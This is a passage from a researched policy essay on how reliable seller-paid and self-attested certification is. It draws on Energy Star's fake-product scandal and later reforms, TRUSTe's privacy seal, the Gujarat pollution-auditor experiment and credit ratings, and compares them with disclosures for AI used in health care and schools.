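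Small clinics still gained from a common rule, because a vendor has to assemble the facts about its tool only once and thousands of clinics don't each have to ask for them. A large hospital group can write the 31 facts into its contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, but a small clinic usually signs the vendor's standard terms. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic, a major record vendor, has promised to keep supplying the documentation voluntarily, but smaller vendors have no obligation to do so.

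The other federal protections leave gaps. Many of the decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, according to Nonalgorithmic. The nondiscrimination rule places its duties on clinics and hospitals rather than vendors, and a clinic can hardly check a tool for bias without knowing what data it was trained on. In June 2026, four months before ONC finalised the repeal, HHS leaders said the health sector wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

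The better objection to HTI-1 is that no independent party checked the vendor's answers, so a false validation figure on a model card would look the same as a true one. The requirement may still have deterred lying, because the eClinicalWorks settlement was a warning to any vendor considering falsifying a condition of its federal certificate. A vendor that exaggerates in a voluntary document probably has less to fear.

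A Medicare pilot suggests what disclosure alone can miss. The pilot uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. That is not an error rate, since a system can reasonably pass doubtful cases to a person. But Medicare had these figures because it kept records after the software went into use, and a model card written beforehand could not have included them.

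### What a clinic can see in December 2026

The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Until then HTI-1 still applies, so a clinic whose certified record system comes with a predictive tool is entitled to see the 31 facts. When the repeal was still a proposal, Drummond Group, a certification company, advised vendors in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* not to remove the disclosures.

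If a vendor refuses, a clinic should not expect the government to step in quickly. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), ONC had already said it would not use its direct review powers against vendors whose only fault was missing a different HTI-1 deadline, 1 January 2026. That promise does not cover the AI disclosures, which had begun a year earlier, but ONC has little reason to enforce the last few weeks of a rule it has just repealed. The clinic would do better to open the model cards now and save copies to compare later with the tool's performance.

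From 28 December, no federal certification rule will entitle a clinic to these facts or require the vendor to keep monitoring its tool. The clinic will have to rely on its contract and whatever the vendor chooses to publish. Certification will still cover functions such as security and data exchange, so a vendor will be able to advertise software with a sepsis alert as "certified" without telling the buyer how often the alert is wrong.

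## Energy Star, privacy seals and labels granted on the applicant's word

Until 2010, most manufacturers that wanted the Energy Star label, the US government's mark for energy-efficient products, only had to send in a form. Vendors that wanted a federal certificate for their record software at least had to take a test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the Energy Star program in 1992, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined it in 1996. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had the label on over 40,000 models. The label was supposed to mean that a product used 10 to 25% less energy than the federal minimum standard allowed. A household can tell that its refrigerator is cold, but not how its electricity use compares with that of other models.

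Federal agencies had to buy products with the Energy Star label, and in 2009 DOE gave the states nearly $300 million for rebates on them.

### Twenty products that did not exist

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test that began in June 2009. Investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with made-up energy figures. Officials approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the test ended in March 2010.

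One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock, listed at 18 by 15 by 10 inches, about the size of a small generator. An automated system passed it because the energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials agreed that probably nobody had read the description. Approval took 30 minutes for a computer monitor and 11 days for an "air cleaner", although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When the investigators submitted a dehumidifier 20% more efficient than any on the official list, someone asked whether the figure was right and accepted an emailed confirmation. Real businesses soon tried to buy from the fake companies, and one asked for large repeat orders of a power adapter.

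Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. For a ventilating fan, officials contacted the testing body that the fake company had named, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the application. They also rejected a light bulb because the company had no results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories to show that it met a safety standard for ozone. The investigators left the box blank, claimed by email that the product complied, and got the label. The application for a string of decorative lights included results from a fictitious laboratory and never received an answer. Of the 16 products that needed no outside proof, officials approved 14 and rejected none.

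Four cases is a small sample, but the rule seems to have worked only when officials insisted on hearing directly from the independent body. A school can do the same by emailing the assessor named on a vendor's certificate and asking what it tested.

EPA and DOE told GAO that they also tested products on sale and that manufacturers reported one another. After competitors complained, DOE did order LG to take the label off some of its refrigerators. But EPA tested no labelled products from 1992 to 2001, and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Officials also hoped that the forms' warning that lying to the government is a crime would deter cheats. The warning cited the wrong part of the US Code, and some forms left it out.

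The undercover test showed that an applicant could easily get the label by lying. It did not measure how many real manufacturers were lying, and EPA ran so few tests of its own that it could hardly have known.

### Independent certification from 2011

The agencies reacted quickly. By 10 April 2010 they had stopped approving products automatically or on the manufacturer's word, according to *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt, 2010). Since 1 January 2011, manufacturers have had to get each new model tested in a laboratory that EPA recognises. They may use the label only after an independent certification body has reviewed the results and certified the model. Energy Star now has more than 20 certification bodies and over 500 laboratories.

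The manufacturer still pays, and it can choose among the certifiers. It may run the tests in its own laboratory if someone from outside witnesses or supervises them, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. The reform added retesting but kept the seller-pays arrangement that caused trouble in the Evolv and Delve cases.

Under the rules Energy Star posted in January 2026, certifiers must retest at least 10% of the models in most product categories every year, and at least 5% in others, such as computers and televisions. EPA may nominate up to half of the models, and the certifier picks the rest at random. EPA can nominate models with high sales, products from companies that have failed before, and those a competitor has complained about. Whenever possible, the certifier takes the product from a shop or warehouse, and it may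 not let the manufacturer choose the sample. Under the procedure EPA set in 2011, the certifier has two days to report a failure, the manufacturer has 20 days to respond, and EPA decides whether to withdraw the label. EPA publishes a list of disqualified models.

Taking the sample from a shop stops a manufacturer from preparing a special unit for the test. But the check isn't independent, because the certifier retests models it certified itself, and each failure may embarrass it and annoy a client. EPA's nominations reduce this problem, as does a separate government-funded DOE programme that targets products with a history of failure or known weaknesses.

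EPA had no statutory power to punish a manufacturer for misusing the Energy Star label. It relied on owning the trademark, which lets it bar a company from using the logo. Any private body that owns a seal can do the same, so TRUSTe and its rivals had the means to be strict.

Some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that certification was becoming expensive and that they might participate less. Many said they could not sell in many markets without the Energy Star label, which probably explains why a much stricter scheme kept going. By that May, EPA had received certified data on about 10,000 new products. Vendors would not face the same pressure to get a new safety certificate for AI products until schools and clinics began to insist on it.

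### How often labelled products fail

The certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023, and 94% complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). EPA disqualified 74 models that year, including 45 lighting products, although certifiers had tested only 132 lighting products and 1,086 others. The figures suggest that about a third of the lighting products failed, compared with fewer than 3% of the rest, but the match is inexact because some disqualifications followed tests from earlier years. EPA published the figures by category, so a buyer could see the problem with lighting, which the 94% average alone would have hidden.

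Products under suspicion can make up half of the tests, so the failure rate among all labelled products is probably below 6%. But the 2011 rules were lenient towards some products. If a manufacturer had qualified a model by testing several units, and the first unit retested missed the standard by less than 5%, the certifier stopped testing and the model kept its label.

The compliance rate seems to have been fairly steady. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reports that a trade association says 97.2% of its certified products complied in 2012, four points above the Energy Star average, which implies an average of about 93%. Nobody has a comparable rate from before the reform, so these figures cannot show how much the reform improved compliance.

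The best data are on LED bulbs, which take about nine months to retest because certifiers run them for 6,000 hours. Energy Star's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022) covers 1,498 bulbs tested from 2015 to 2020. EPA disqualified 14% of them. Among the 53 manufacturers with at least five bulbs tested, the share disqualified ranged from 0% to 67%. One manufacturer had 37 failures among 100 bulbs, and another had only one among 60. All of these bulbs had passed independent certification before they went on sale, which is a good reason not to rely on certification without follow-up testing.

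A factory often sells the same bulb to several companies, which each sell it under their own brand. A shopper comparing two brands may be looking at identical bulbs, just as a school comparing two rival chatbots may be looking at products that run on the same model. The assessment identifies factories only by code letters, except for a few that won awards for good results. EPA sends each factory a letter with its results and advises brand owners to ask for it. Shoppers must rely on the list of disqualified models.

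A record with no failures may mean little if few bulbs were tested. Fourteen manufacturers had no failures, but several of them had only five bulbs tested, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. For the manufacturer that passed all 33 of its tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

EPA used the results to target the worst manufacturers, testing more of their bulbs and demanding extra quality checks from the brands that sold them. The failure rate for LED bulbs fell from 18% in 2017 to 11% in 2020. The rate for compact fluorescents, an older type of bulb, had fallen by a third between 2013 and 2016, and four of the five worst manufacturers did not certify any under the next version of the standard. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from better technology, but removing manufacturers that repeatedly failed very likely helped.

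### Energy Star in 2026

A label can be accurate and still not help anyone choose. Energy Star is meant to identify roughly the top quarter of models. In 2010, EPA estimated that more than 87% of standard dishwashers would meet the existing specification, so the label would have been of little use to shoppers even if every manufacturer had been honest. EPA replaced that specification with one that only about 21% of models were likely to meet.

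According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), EPA has not worked on new specifications since early 2025, when news emerged of its plans to abolish the scheme. It had already ended the label for most lighting in December 2024, on the grounds that lighting in general had become efficient. Congress has kept the scheme running and set aside at least $33 million for EPA's part of it in the 2026 budget.

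In March 2026 DOE and EPA (2026) agreed that DOE would take over as lead agency for Energy Star, and they finished a transition plan on 28 August. The handover should be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) quotes one supporter who thinks DOE's record with a similar partnership on buildings is a good sign. The retesting rules were still in force in January, but as of May the latest published results were for 2023. Shoppers can still be fairly confident that a labelled refrigerator meets the standard, although the standard is getting old.

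### The websites that bought a privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites from the late 1990s, for up to $7,999 a year. A site had to have a privacy policy, describe its own practices to TRUSTe and accept a process for handling complaints. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to a comprehensive privacy law. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than others.

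Edelman took about half a million of the web's most popular sites from a large American internet provider's list and looked up each site's safety rating from SiteAdvisor. The company's robots visited websites, gave every sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that came back. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware, software that secretly tracks the user. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly, then compared the ratings with the seal companies' membership lists.

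| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. This is adverse selection, as in the earlier example of a seal that the wrong vendors seek. About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Nearly 95% of sealed sites were trustworthy, so the seal was only weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy.

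The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, a check on whether sealed sites were just bigger and more complicated, with more for a robot to find fault with. It also remained after adjusting for popularity and for whether the address ended in .com or .org. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but anyone could look at the worst sites. One of them, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week.

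TRUSTe's membership also seemed to get worse over time. None of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This trend is weaker evidence, because Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, and a dishonest site from 1999 may have closed before SiteAdvisor could rate it. But Edelman's explanation is plausible. Well-known companies gave the seal a good reputation, and less trustworthy companies then paid for the seal to benefit from that reputation.

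The Better Business Bureau, a network of American business associations, offered a seal called BBBOnline that was harder to get. Applicants first had to join their local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of the seal's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected in an ordinary group of that size. A result that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so it is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the strict seal worked. Applicants faced a backlog and slow approval, and BBBOnline later closed its privacy seal to new members, apparently because too few sites wanted it.

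### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC's case

When Edelman published an early version of the study in September 2006, TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named as examples had left the programme, the third had appeared on TRUSTe's list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

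The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly right. TRUSTe's rules did not cover how many emails a site sent or what software it offered for download, so a site could bombard its customers with email and still qualify for the seal. Most visitors would not have known that. The figures on applicants don't refute Edelman's result, because a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still attract a worse group than average. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months, and that the site listed by mistake and several of its sister sites had stayed on the public list for at least 17 months.

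TRUSTe had little reason to look for problems, because it earned a fee for each member and nothing for rejecting an applicant. According to Edelman, it had revoked two seals in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

In November 2014, eight years after the first version of Edelman's paper, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every sealed site each year but had skipped the check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let members go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case concerned broken promises, so the FTC did not have to decide whether the seal's standards were too low. A certifier could have legally sold an equally weak seal if it had promised less and kept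 its word.

### Seals for school software

Schools meet similar seals when they buy software. In 2014 a think tank called the Future of Privacy Forum and a software trade association launched the Student Privacy Pledge, a list of public promises about pupils' data. A company joined by signing, so the pledge was a self-attestation with a logo, though a company that broke its promises risked an FTC case for deception. Illuminate Education, whose software New York City's schools used, signed the pledge. In January 2022 hackers reached the data of about 820,000 current and former pupils in the city. The Forum removed Illuminate from the pledge that August, after the city said the company had failed to encrypt some of the data. The Forum retired the pledge in 2025.

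Other seals involve an outside review that the vendor pays for. The most important fall under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. The FTC approves private "safe harbor" programmes, and a company that follows the rules of one counts as complying with the law. The seal therefore gives the company legal protection as well as a badge, which is a strong selling point for the certifier even if its reviews are not strict.

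Regulators have found fault with two of these certifiers. TRUSTe paid New York State $100,000 in 2017 for failing to properly check children's websites for tracking by outside companies. In 2021 the FTC took Aristotle International off its approved list after raising concerns about how well it monitored its members.

*"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) is the closest equivalent to Edelman's test for children's products. The researchers ran 5,855 free Android apps for children on phones that recorded what data each app collected and where it sent them. Most of the apps potentially broke COPPA, and the researchers found no clear sign that apps certified under safe harbor programmes protected children any better. The apps were mostly games and other consumer products rather than the platforms that schools buy, so the results may not apply to those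 platforms. But the researchers observed what the apps did, whereas many privacy reviews rely largely on a vendor's policies and answers.

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of school chatbots with and without a seal. Even a strict privacy seal, like a SOC 2 report, would not cover the advice a chatbot gives pupils.

### What happens when labels compete

Several organisations now offer seals for school software, and some offer certificates for AI. Economists have studied the same crowding among ecolabels, which mark products as good for the environment. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) shows that if buyers are even a little unsure how demanding a label is, it can lose much of its value, and that a product with a bad reputation suffers most.

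Suppose a school thinks a new AI seal is equally likely to be strict, meaning it goes to safe products and no others, or worthless, meaning it goes to every product. The school also thinks a little-known vendor's chatbot has a 30% chance of being safe, and then learns that the chatbot has the seal. If the school knew the seal was strict, it could be sure the chatbot was safe. But because the seal may be worthless, the chance of this chatbot having it was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.65, and the chance that the chatbot is safe rises only to 0.3 ÷ 0.65, about 46%. The chance that the seal is strict also drops, from 50% to 23%.

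The seal is now less useful to the next vendor that displays it. If the school thought that vendor's product had a 60% chance of being safe, the seal would have raised that estimate to 75% before the first chatbot appeared, but now raises it only to 66%. A careful vendor may also decide against the seal because of who else has it, which leaves the seal to less careful vendors. The paper finds that adding more labels makes the confusion worse, since buyers then have several uncertain standards to interpret.

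Fischer and Lyon (2014) show in *Competing Environmental Labels* that a strict label run by a campaign group and a weaker one run by the industry can together do less for the environment than the strict label alone, even when buyers are assumed to understand both perfectly. Some companies that would otherwise have done nothing improve enough to earn the weaker label, but others that would have met the strict standard settle for the easier one.

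Whether a weak seal raises or lowers the total amount of safety work depends on how many vendors switch to it from a strict seal and how many take it up after doing nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three vendors each do 10 units of safety work to earn a strict seal, for a total of 30. If two of them switch to a new industry seal that takes only 4 units, the total falls to 18. Three vendors that had been doing nothing would have to take up the weak seal to make up the loss, and with four or more the total would rise above 30.

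There is less evidence than theory about competition between labels. BBBOnline's strict seal stopped accepting new members while TRUSTe's easier one continued, but BBBOnline's slow approval may be as much to blame as competition. In 2011, Energy Star's partners worried that a new "Most Efficient" mark for the best products would undermine the ordinary label. EPA's interviews and focus groups suggested that consumers did not expect it to do harm. However, both marks came from a single agency, so manufacturers could not get easier terms by threatening to switch to a rival.

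### Europe's limits on home-made labels

The European Union has banned some green labels in response to their spread. Since 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 has forbidden businesses to show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority set it up or it is based on a certification scheme. A company can no longer print a green leaf of its own design on its packaging and let shoppers assume that somebody checked the product.

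The directive also defines what counts as a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, develop them in consultation with experts and other interested parties, and admit on fair terms any business that can meet them. It must have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label when a business breaks the rules. The body that monitors compliance must be independent of both the scheme's owner and the business that uses the label. TRUSTe would not meet this condition because it owned its seal and also did the checking.

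The rules leave out several features that made the reformed Energy Star more reliable. They don't set a minimum standard for earning a label, so a scheme can be independent, open and very easy to pass. They also don't require the scheme to buy products from shops for retesting, or to publish how many fail. The business using the label can still pay for its own assessment.

They also cover only labels about a product's environmental or social characteristics. A website badge promising that a chatbot is "safe for children" would probably not be covered. The directive protects consumers, and a school that buys software for its pupils is not legally a consumer.

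## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

A business that uses a label under the EU directive can still pay for its own assessment, as vendors do when they buy a SOC 2 report or an AI certificate. The Evolv and Delve cases suggest that assessors write worse reports when the seller chooses and pays them. The cases cannot show how much worse, because nobody knows what an assessor with nothing at stake would have written about the same company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this difference among pollution auditors in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

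### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid the firm that audited it. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

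The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors, factories and campaigners all thought the system was failing, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board ignored them.

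Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and the plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Three visits with proper sampling and laboratory tests cost an auditor roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. An auditor who charged the going rate and did all the work would have lost money, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures.

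### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed scheme, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts, each meant to close a loophole the others would leave open.

| Change | How it worked | What could happen without it |
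|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers allotted an auditor to each plant by lot | Plants shop for a lenient auditor |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Every audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough for the sampling and a small profit | Auditors save money by not measuring |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | Auditors pocket the higher fee, or plants pay them on the side |
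| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | Auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the backchecks | Careful and careless auditors earn the same |

Auditors knew there was a 20% chance of a backcheck, but not which plants the colleges would visit. Half of the backchecks took place within ten days of the audit, with the same equipment and at the same chimney or waste pipe. At the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator. Those visits showed how accurate the ordinary audits were.

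### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the backchecks found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

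Plants spending only enough on pollution control to meet the limit would not explain this clustering, because the colleges' readings would then have clustered there too. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day. That might account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to have brought so many different plants to just below the same number. Advance notice also cannot explain why audits were more accurate in the reformed scheme, because plants there knew when their auditor was coming too.

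The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Measuring very low pollution properly costs money, and the auditors seem to have reported a figure just within the limit by default. As in Lizzeri's example of the vague seal, the cleanest plants got no credit for being better than the rest.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the legal limits, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. The difference of 29 percentage points is the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant, and it directly measures what auditor capture can do. A reading that auditors reported as compliant had at best a 66% chance (56 in 85) of being within the limits, compared with 56% for a reading picked at random with no audit.

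| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that backchecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | 29% | about 5% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was true, at best | 66% | 92% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors in the reformed scheme still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

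### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and the researchers used it to combine pollutants that come in different units. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the overall cut at 28%.

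Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants also account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly far above the limits and stayed above them. These plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit. The board's penalties had not changed, but the dirtiest plants cut their pollution once the board was likely to learn about it.

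More frequent checking by the board itself had less effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a parallel experiment in their 2013 report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Retired officials raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year per plant. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The analysis was preliminary, and the difference between the two experiments' results could also be chance.

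Each year about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report. The researchers suspected that especially dirty plants in the unreformed group were among them, partly because the fall in pollution was smaller, and could have been chance, when they counted only the plants that had submitted reports. Plants in the reformed group submitted reports about as often as the others, even though an honest audit might give a dirty plant a stronger reason to skip it.

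The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They called the figures tentative because they had to borrow estimates of the harm pollution does.

The public policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that a long and expensive trial was needed to show that auditors are more honest when the companies they audit do not choose and pay them. The blogger called the old system a disingenuous baseline and said that some Indian states already assigned auditors randomly for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but the old system was the normal one, and companies still choose and pay the auditors for their SOC 2 reports and AI certificates. The experiment also measured how much honest auditing changed the plants' behaviour, which was much less obvious.

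### The same auditors behaved differently

Auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme, so it might have attracted the more honest firms. The researchers could check this because 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked in both groups at once. Each of these firms had the same staff, equipment and reputation in both groups.

These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading for a plant assigned to them than for a plant that had hired them. Among all firms the difference was 15 points, so the choice of firms does not explain the result. Neither does the extra income, which a firm could have spent on better work for all its clients. The researchers also compared each audit reading with its backcheck. The difference within firms pointed the same way, but this evidence is weaker because chance alone would produce a difference that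 large about one time in eight.

A buyer in Gujarat would have learned little from the audit firm's name on a report without also knowing who had hired the firm. An assessor can do good work for one client and poor work for another, so looking for a reputable one, as schools and clinics are often told to do, is sensible but not enough.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment gives only a few hints about how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. With 473 plants, testing each change separately would not have given a clear answer.

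The accuracy bonus probably helped. When it began, the pollution reported by auditors in the reformed group rose suddenly by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such rise in the other group. But this comparison was not part of the random design. Around the same time, each auditor also learned how the researchers would score accuracy, with the first year's readings as the example, and that feedback alone might have made auditors more careful. Auditors in the reformed group had reported more pollution from the start, so the bonus was clearly not essential.

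There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improve accuracy. When a college had recently visited one of a firm's clients in the unreformed group, the firm's audits of its other clients became more accurate. Auditors in this group had not expected backchecks, and apparently adjusted once they realised their work might be checked.

The higher fee probably would not have worked by itself. It paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but a proper audit cost them about 26,000 rupees more than an invented report. An auditor who did not fear a backcheck would have made more money by continuing to invent reports.

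The experiment also changed who chose the auditor and who paid at the same time. Research funds covered the fees, so plants in the reformed group paid nothing. It is therefore unclear how honest an auditor would be if the audited company paid a fixed fee but someone else chose the auditor. That arrangement would be much easier to set up for AI vendors, and Gujarat eventually adopted it.

### Credit ratings

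Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer a comparison from a much richer industry. Most charge the company whose bonds they rate, but some charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

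The study supports the idea that payment influenced the ratings, because the gap between the two agencies' ratings grew with the amount of business the client could offer. The companies were not assigned to agencies at random, and the agencies may have used different methods, but a difference in method would not normally produce that pattern.

Griffin and Tang, in another 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams within a single rating agency. One team rated new securities backed by bundles of loans, and the other monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, made more accurate judgments, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Like the Gujarat firms that worked in both groups, the agency reached different judgments depending on how closely its staff's work was tied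 to the client's payments.

Reforms of the ratings industry have mostly left issuers to choose who rates them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to payment upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it likes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to a competitor.

### Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

Defenders of letting sellers pay their assessors reasonably argue that an assessor depends on its reputation. If it passes too many bad products, buyers will stop trusting its certificates and sellers will stop paying for them. This argument is strongest where a few large assessors dominate the market, because each has a lot of future business to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have a better incentive in concentrated markets, and in a companion paper they found some evidence that auditors known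 for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

Still, auditors in this market filed false reports for 29% of readings. An auditor could have one reputation for accuracy and another for leniency, and the plants doing the hiring mostly wanted leniency. The firms that worked in both groups are the best test of the argument. Their reputations were at risk in both, yet they reported less honestly for the plants that hired them.

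A concentrated market does not seem to be enough either. The few agencies that dominate credit rating had decades of reputation to protect when they gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. American company auditing is also concentrated, and after its scandals Congress created an oversight body in 2002 rather than rely on reputation. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

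Reputation works only when people find out about bad assessments. Bond investors eventually learn whether a borrower has defaulted, but a school may never learn what its assessor missed. Most companies that assess AI are also too new to have much of a record. Reputation failed in the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues even though buyers saw the result of every purchase.

### What Gujarat kept

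The board approved the reform in 2012, but getting the High Court's permission took another three years. The new rules date from 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Software has assigned auditors at random since March 2015, so neither the plants nor the officials choose them, and the plants pay a fixed price.

J-PAL's press release from the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also promised that somebody would double-check the auditors' work. By 2019, officials were reading the audit reports in the office, but the board had not hired anyone to go back into the field and measure. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the reason was a shortage of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors. The researchers had not recommended the accuracy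 bonus to the board.

Gujarat has kept assigning auditors at random. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the board would allot auditors "through randomization" despite the pandemic, and CAG, India's national audit office, also says the board assigns auditors every year. But nobody appears to have published new backchecks, so it is unknown whether audits in Gujarat are still more accurate than before the reform. The researchers thought side payments could easily undermine a higher fee if nobody rechecked the readings, though random assignment makes such payments harder to arrange.

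Later research by members of the same team used sensors instead of auditors. Factories in Surat fitted sensors that send live particulate readings to the regulator, and the researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories to a market in pollution permits. J-PAL reports that those factories cut emissions by 20 to 30% compared with the others. A permit market depends on a trustworthy measure of each factory's pollution, which sensors can provide all year without an auditor's visit.

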